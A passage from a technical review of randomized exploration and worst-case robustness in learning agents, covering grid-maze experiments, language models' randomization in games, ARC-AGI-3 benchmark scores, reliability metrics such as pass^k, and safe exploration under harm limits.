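Training on original tasks alone improved both scores but widened the gap between them. Including changed tasks in training more than doubled success on new changed tasks, with almost no loss on the original ones. Having the agent label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising helped further. Extra rewards for useful patterns of these labels added at most one point, and one such scheme reduced success on changed tasks to 25.1%.

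These results agree with the mouse and cheese experiments, although changed tasks made up half of AGNI's training set, while 10% revealing mazes were enough for domain randomization in those experiments. AGNI's training did not search for the tasks where the agent's current regret was highest, so the results do not test minimax regret training. On a second set of tasks, the improvement was small in absolute terms, with success on changed tasks rising from 2.7% to 5.0%.

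### Unpredictability after alignment training

In games such as rock-paper-scissors, unlike in these tasks, an opponent benefits from predicting a player's moves, so the player can guarantee the best expected result only by choosing its moves at random. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested how well language models randomize their moves before and after alignment training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer.

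West and Potts compared two base models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four aligned versions of each. The models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. They also played a version of hide-and-seek in which they chose one of seven hiding places each round. Their opponent knew the probability of each possible next move, but not which one the model would draw, and always played the best response to the most probable move. The table shows results, in percent of rounds, for the base models and for Llama-Instruct, Meta's own aligned version.

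| | Rock-paper-scissors, wins | Rock-paper-scissors, losses | Hide-and-seek, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 33.3 | 33.3 | 85.7 |
| Base, 8 billion | 26.3 | 47.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama-Instruct, 8 billion | 20.9 | 57.8 | 43.5 |
| Base, 70 billion | 34.4 | 49.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama-Instruct, 70 billion | 17.0 | 67.1 | 31.0 |

The opponent in these games counters the model's most probable move, so the model's loss rate equals the average probability of that move, apart from random variation. Llama-Instruct with 70 billion parameters thus put about two thirds of its probability on one move in a typical round of rock-paper-scissors, and almost all of it in some rounds. The base models had the best net result at both sizes and in both games, although their move probabilities were also some way from equal.

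The aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. They had similar trouble with random numbers. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favored 7. Their lists of ten such numbers usually had no repeats, whereas truly random lists most often contained three repeated numbers.

One plausible reason is that alignment training rewards good answers on average and does little to keep a model using several equally good ones. The study compares finished models, so it cannot isolate this cause. It also doesn't show what training against an opponent would do. Leike and colleagues' A2C agent learned to randomize through many runs in a room with a hostile opponent, while the Llama models had only a description of the game and a record of the previous rounds. The game also had no unknown environment to explore, so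 the results are evidence about how the models randomize their moves, not about how they explore.

### A random string as a seed

Language models often fail to follow a probability distribution even when they can describe it correctly. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found that models largely overcome this problem when the prompt includes a short instruction to write down a random string first and then use it to make the choice.

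The models found their own ways to convert a string of characters into a choice. One common method is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For the string "k7R", the codes are 107, 55 and 82, which add up to 244. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so if 0 stands for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, the model plays paper.

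This works even if the model favors some characters, because the biases tend to cancel out in the sum. Suppose there are $M$ options, where $M$ is a prime number, and the model draws $n$ characters independently. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the distribution of the $i$-th character's remainder and equal probabilities, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences. Misaki and Akiba prove that the same distance for the final choice is at most

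$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}2d_i.$$

If one remainder has a probability of 53.3% and the other two have 23.3% each, then $d_i=0.2$. With ten such characters, the bound for the final choice is below 0.0001. The characters in a real model's string depend on each other. A second theorem gives a similar guarantee for this case if the model combines the characters with a suitable randomly chosen hash function.

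Misaki and Akiba tried the prompt in matches of 100 rounds against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs. The programs could look for patterns in all previous moves, while the model saw none of them. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero, as it would be with perfectly random play. It scored lower when the prompt only told it to choose randomly, and lost consistently when it could choose as it liked.

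The string plays the same role as the seed at the start of the input to von Oswald and colleagues' grid agent. The two are most similar in a variant where Misaki and Akiba supplied a new random string from outside for every run, which also improved the results.

The grid agent used its worst-case score to learn which routes to combine, but a language model given a random string still needs a suitable set of options to randomize over. In rock-paper-scissors those options are well known. In the treasure grid, choosing between row and column sweeps with equal probability would not improve the worst case. Misaki and Akiba tested how models choose among given options and produce varied writing, but did not test searches of an unknown environment.

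The string must also be unpredictable to the opponent. In one experiment, Misaki and Akiba switched off the random sampling of words, and the model still produced complex strings, especially after long reasoning. But an opponent who ran the same model on the same input would get the same string. The method can also fail if the model uses only the first character of a biased string, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may make mistakes in the arithmetic. An agent that can run code could avoid these problems by calling a random number generator.

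### What a perfect score on unfamiliar games covers

Since these studies, the strongest models have become very good at exploring. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all 135 games and every frontier model tested scored below 1%.

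A level's score is the squared ratio of a person's action count to the agent's, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Each level's score is capped at 100%, so an unusually fast level cannot make up for a slow one. The person was also new to the game and had to explore it, so the score does not measure regret. At launch, the person used for comparison was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes the comparison player as the median player who completed the level, an easier standard.

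ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model must select what to keep in its notes as it plays. The adapted setup uses the developer's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long records. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results published on December 4. The table combines these with ARC Prize's earlier figures for GPT-6 Astra.

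| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. The difference between the setups fits Rentschler and Roberts's finding that exploration helps an agent only if it remembers what it found. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning preserved.

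A perfect average score on ARC-AGI-3 is also the worst-case score for the games tested in that run. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human standard. Because no level can score above 100%, the average can reach 100% only if every level does.

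A score of 70.3% is much harder to interpret. An agent could get it by using 19% more actions than a person on every level. If all games count equally, an agent could also get it by playing perfectly in about seven games out of ten and making no progress in the others. An agent could even score 99% while failing completely in one game out of 100.

The perfect score also does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do in games chosen because it plays them badly. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some games hidden so developers cannot train models on them, but it does not select games against a particular model. Results from another benchmark suggest that the choice of games matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, to 30.2%, but improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private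 set of puzzle games called Witness. In a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

A stricter test would generate variations of the games and search for those where the agent fails, as Ruderman and colleagues did with mazes. ARC-AGI-3 also has deterministic rules and fixed goals. An agent that plays it perfectly has shown that it can explore efficiently, but it has not faced an opponent that could exploit predictable behavior.

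### Success in every run

An agent that gets a perfect score in one run may score lower in the next. GPT-6 Astra's six scores in the adapted setup, each at a different level of reasoning effort, ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the highest effort did not give the best score. Some published scores also exclude failed runs. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by using a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and keeping the higher score.

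τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, measures reliability over repeated runs with a quantity called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs of a task. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success. If $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, the runs are independent and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k},\qquad\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

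An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%. A second agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. It also gets a perfect 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, compared with 0.64 for the first agent, even though it never succeeds on its worst task.

For exploring agents, pass^k can give a higher score to the strategy with the weaker worst case. Suppose the agents in the four-by-four grid have only 8 steps to find the treasure, and all 15 cells are equally likely to hold it. An agent that always walks the tour forwards always finds the treasure in 8 of the cells and never finds it in the other 7. An agent that tosses a coin to choose the direction always finds it in the middle cell of the tour and half of the time in each of the other 14.

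| | Average success | Success in the worst cell | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forwards | 53% | 0% | 53% | 53% |
| Coin toss for direction | 53% | 50% | 7% | 99.6% |

Developers who select agents by pass^8 would choose the one that always walks forwards, although an opponent who knows its route can make it fail every time.

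## What small-grid results can and cannot show about larger settings

Von Oswald and colleagues believe that their theory also applies to large, practical settings, but they call their evidence a first conceptual step and leave scaling up for future work. Proposition 1, their result on when randomizing lowers the worst-case loss, applies to environment families and networks of any size. However, it assumes that good strategies exist for the agent to mix, and does not show how training would find them. Training found them in the grid under favorable conditions. There were only 24 environments, runs took little compute, the imagined opponent never learned the seed, and the agent could not destroy anything.

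No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger exploring agent. The closest work at a larger scale is by Nagarajan and colleagues, who gave random input to language models of up to 2 billion parameters. They wanted varied output and did not train the models for the worst case.

### Finding the worst environment

If each cell of a 15-by-15 grid can be either a wall or open, there are $2^{225}$ possible layouts, or about $5\times10^{67}$. A computer testing a trillion layouts per second would need more than $10^{48}$ years to try them all.

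Random testing can at least put an upper bound on how common bad environments are. If the agent always fails in a share $s$ of environments, the probability that $n$ random tests all miss them is $(1-s)^n$. This falls below 5% once $s$ exceeds about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $n$ tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the share is at most about $3/n$. Ruling out a share of one in a million at this confidence level takes about three million tests.

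Randomized agents need even more testing. If an agent fails half of its runs in bad environments, one run per environment will miss half of those environments on average, and the limit rises to $6/n$. The limit is also of little use when an opponent chooses the layout. If one layout in a million is bad, the 15-by-15 grid still has more than $10^{61}$ bad layouts, and the opponent needs to find only one of them. A guided search may find a bad layout much sooner than random testing, but a search that finds none doesn't give a comparable limit on how common they are.

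Testers can also extrapolate from the environments they have tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful answers from language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They tested 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast $p$, the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous request among up to 90,000. In their method, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

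The same calculation could apply to an exploring agent. Suppose its probability of failure, $p$, is 0.1% in the worst of 100 environments and 1% in the worst of 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of environments, it reaches about 2.05 at 100,000 environments, which is a 13% probability of failure in the worst of them.

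The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and about a third were too low. Jones and colleagues assume that cases in testing and later use come from the same distribution, and that opponents do not adapt. Their method also requires failure probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A deterministic agent in a deterministic maze either always fails or never does, so the method cannot extrapolate from a set of tests without failures.

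A larger family may also include environments that no agent can solve. In the treasure grid the agent can reach every cell, but walls in a random layout often block every path from the start to the treasure. Training on the lowest return would then concentrate on unsolvable layouts. Training on the highest regret avoids this problem in principle, because regret is zero where no agent can succeed. But Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that common estimates of regret correlate with the agent's success rate rather than with its regret. Training methods that use these estimates spend much of their time on environments the agent has already mastered.

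Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting environments by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their method produced more robust agents than older methods did in several navigation tasks, including one where a simulated robot senses only its surroundings. They restrict it to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

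The score could mislead training for an agent that has to randomize. In the T-maze, no agent can guarantee a success rate above one half. An agent that tosses a coin achieves that rate wherever the goal is, so the score stays at its maximum and training would keep returning to a maze where the agent has nothing left to learn.

### Why the measured worst case can be too low

A tester estimates performance in each environment from a limited number of seeds, and the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be lower than the true minimum. Suppose a randomized agent performs equally well in all 24 cells of the treasure grid, and its return in each cell has a standard deviation of 0.69, as it would if the agent were equally likely to reach the cell on any step from 1 to 24. With ten seeds, the average for a cell has a standard error of $0.69/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.22. The lowest of 24 independent,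 normally distributed averages is typically 1.95 standard errors below the true value, so the apparent worst case is about 0.43 too low.

This error is large, at more than half the difference between the worst case of the best deterministic agent (−0.4) and that of the mixture of four routes (0.3). It affects only randomized agents, because a deterministic agent gets the same return every time. Its size depends on the mixture. It is very small for the coin toss between route A and its mirror image, because both routes reach the worst cell, the far corner, on the same step. The calculation also treats the cells as independent, which is not quite true if the tester uses the same ten seeds for every cell, because a route that reaches one cell early must reach others late.

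The error shrinks slowly as seeds are added, and reaching 0.05 would take about 730 seeds per cell. It also grows with the number of environments. If an agent performed equally well in 10,000 environments and was tested with ten seeds in each, its apparent worst case would be about 0.8 too low.

A cheaper remedy is to pick the environment with the lowest average and score it again on fresh seeds. Let $\hat e$ be that environment, $\hat V(\hat e)$ its average in the first test and $\tilde V(\hat e)$ its average on the fresh seeds. If the first test covered the entire family, then

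$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat e)]\;\le\;J_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\tilde V(\hat e)].$$

The first inequality holds because the lowest average cannot exceed the average for the truly worst environment. The second holds because the fresh score is correct on average for $\hat e$, which may not be the worst environment. The two scores therefore err in opposite directions on average, and a study should report both. If the tester tried only some of the environments, the true worst-case score may be lower than both.

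Rutherford and colleagues use a similar procedure, running an agent ten times in each of 10,000 random, solvable environments and then running it again in the few percent where it did worst. In one of their navigation tasks, agents from different training methods had similar average success, but their success differed in the environments where each did worst.

Worst-case results can also vary widely between training runs. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports three training runs of a method that guides four agents across an 8-by-8 grid while an attacker distorts what they observe. Average success under attack was 94.6% to 95.1% in all three runs, but the lowest success rates across the tested attacks were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. Researchers who train each agent only once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the training objective.

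### The cost of training

According to von Oswald and colleagues, using $m$ seeds multiplies training time and memory by roughly $m$. If all 300 candidate sets of weights face all 24 treasure positions with ten seeds each, a single update takes

$$300\times24\times10=72{,}000$$

runs of up to 50 steps. Von Oswald and colleagues used a cluster of 16 A100 graphics processors, on and off for two weeks, to search for good settings for this small grid. With 10,000 environments instead of 24, each update would take 30 million runs.

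The type of training they used, which compares random changes to the weights, has since become much faster for large networks. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) build each random change from two thin matrices instead of one full matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters and large numbers of candidates. They also trained a language model from scratch with more than a million candidates per update.

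Fine-tuning an existing model may need far fewer candidates. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results for language models with billions of parameters, using very few candidates per update. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that earlier work often needed about 30 candidates when answers were scored only as right or wrong. They attribute part of the difficulty of using few candidates to ties. If two candidates get the same number of answers right, comparing them doesn't show which change was better.

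Ties could be a bigger problem in worst-case training, because a candidate can improve in 23 cells without changing its score in the worst one. Even with 30 candidates, an update in the treasure grid would take 7,200 runs. If each run took a language-model agent one minute, each update would need 120 hours of running time, although many runs could take place at once. None of these studies trained agents on their worst environment or tested whether they learned to randomize, so they show only that one part of the method now takes fewer resources.

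Another way to save computation is to keep a short list of hard environments, as prioritized level replay does, instead of trying every environment in every update. The list would need to be refreshed often, because the agent's worst environment changes as it learns. Training on an outdated list could lead a randomized agent to perform well in a few old environments and poorly elsewhere.

### Opponents who learn the seed

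An oblivious adversary is a good model of an environment that does not depend on the agent's random choices, such as a collapsed building that a rescue robot must search. It also suits an opponent who must act first, such as a thief who hides stolen goods before a security robot begins its round. The thief may have watched the robot for months, but this does not weaken the guarantee if the robot uses a fresh random seed for each round.

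The guarantee fails if the opponent can see the agent's first moves before placing the treasure. In the mixture of route A, route B and their mirror images, the first two moves identify the route. Route A begins by going up and then right, and its mirror image by going right and then up. Route B begins by going right twice, and its mirror image by going up twice. An opponent who can still place the treasure after these two moves can choose the worst cell for that route, which lowers the expected return from 0.3 to −0.5. An agent with more routes that share the same opening moves would reveal its plan later.

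How the agent receives its randomness also affects how predictable it is. The grid agent's seed is the first item in its input, so anyone who can read that input at the start can predict the entire run. The seed may also be easy to guess. If it comes from a clock that counts seconds, an opponent who knows the minute in which the run started has only 60 possibilities to check. An agent that draws a fresh random number before each move is safer against an opponent who can read its record, because the record contains only the draws for moves it has already made. But an opponent who sees only the moves could learn as much from them as from the grid agent's moves.

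Large models can also be much more predictable than instructed. Misaki and Akiba asked GPT-4o to answer "heads" with 30% probability and "tails" with 70%, and it answered "tails" in all 1,000 trials. With their random-string prompt, DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched a random number generator when choosing among up to 64 options. A larger agent may therefore be able to carry out a complicated mixture of strategies, but testers should check its actual choices rather than assume it follows its instructions.

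### When exploration can cause irreversible harm

If one of the two locking doors hides a fatal trap, choosing by coin toss lowers the worst-case probability of death from 1 to 1/2. Exploring cannot lower it further, because the agent can find the trap only by walking into it.

Information from one agent can still help others. Suppose 100 robots must each go through one of two doors, and the left one has a trap behind it. If they all go left, all 100 are lost. If each tosses a coin, about 50 are lost. If one goes first while the others wait to see whether it survives, at most one is lost, wherever the trap is. The robots would need to be able to wait for one another and learn from another robot's loss, which the treasure-grid training did not teach.

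The options are better when some way of acting is safe in every environment. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, study this case. They keep the agent's expected harm below a limit while it adapts to an unknown environment. In a simulator, where harm costs nothing, their method draws sample environments and learns a nearly optimal strategy for each distinct type, along with one cautious strategy that is safe in all of them. In the real environment, the agent then proceeds as follows:

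1. It selects the learned strategy with the highest predicted reward.
2. At first it uses only the cautious strategy. Later it chooses between the two at random before each run, giving the selected strategy a small probability.
3. It compares its average reward and harm with what the simulator predicted for this environment type.
4. If the results do not match, it discards the selected strategy and tries the next one. If they continue to match, it gradually uses the selected strategy more often.

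Suppose the cautious strategy's expected harm is 1 point below the limit, and an untested strategy's could be up to 10 points above it. Ignoring small corrections, the method would initially use the untested strategy in about one run in 21. Even in the worst case, expected harm would stay about half a point below the limit. The method randomizes to limit how often it uses a risky strategy, whereas the grid agent randomizes to be unpredictable.

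Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit throughout and gets close to the best permitted reward. The limit applies to expected harm, so a single run can still do a lot of damage. The proof also assumes that the real environment comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it does not cover an opponent who picks a rare environment. It further requires a strategy that is safe in every environment by some margin, and no such strategy exists for the two doors. Where one does exist, halving the margin means the agent needs about four times as much experience.

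Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment used a 7-by-7 grid with a known map and known danger zones. Only the probability that a move goes astray varied. A short route to the goal passed between danger zones and a longer one followed the edge, so the agent needed to learn whether the short route was safe enough. In ten test environments, all the methods compared stayed within the harm limit, and the new method had about half the regret of the best alternative. But learning one number on a known map is much easier than searching an unknown maze. If ten values are enough to cover one unknown property, six independent properties require a million combinations. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training in advance helps little when the family of environments is this varied.

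### Agents that no longer need to randomize

An agent that gets the best possible return in every environment gains nothing from randomizing. However, von Oswald and colleagues note that training may not find such an agent, even if the network is large enough.

A more capable agent may benefit less from randomizing its search, because it may make better use of clues. Suppose an agent opens boxes one at a time to find an object. With 24 boxes, a random order lowers the worst case from 24 looks to an expected 12.5. If the agent can rule out 20 of the boxes in advance, a random order saves only 1.5 looks, and if the agent can identify the right box, a random order saves none. A study of a very capable agent could find almost no benefit from randomizing, even if the benefit would be large in environments with fewer clues.

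### What a larger study should measure

A larger study could use 15-by-15 mazes in which the agent cannot see the treasure or the distant walls. To show that worst-case training produces useful randomness at this scale, it would need to report the following:

- **Average return, worst-case return and regret for four types of agent.** These are agents trained on the average or on the worst case, each with either a fixed seed or a new seed per run. The deterministic agent trained on its worst case failed to train properly in the treasure grid, so a larger study would need a version that works.
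- **The worst-case result of every training run.** If the results vary as much as in the path-finding study, where their standard deviation was about 6 percentage points, it would take about a dozen runs per agent for a difference of 5 points to be twice its standard error.
- **The search for bad environments.** Each agent needs its own search of equal length, because the worst environment for one agent may be easy for another. The study should also report the number of random tests and failures, so that readers can work out how common bad environments might be.
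- **Worst-case scores before and after retesting on fresh seeds.** The number of seeds matters too, since the first score is more biased when there are few of them.
- **The spread of returns between seeds in the worst environments.** This should include the share of runs that end in irreversible harm, which a good expected return can hide.
- **Performance against better-informed opponents.** One opponent would know only the agent's weights, another would also see its first few moves, and a third would know the seed. A randomized agent that still beat the best possible deterministic agent against the third opponent would point to an error in the test, because knowing the seed makes every run predictable.
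- **The total number of runs and the computing time.** A deterministic agent with the same training budget, and another with a larger network, would show whether the same resources could have improved the worst case without randomness.
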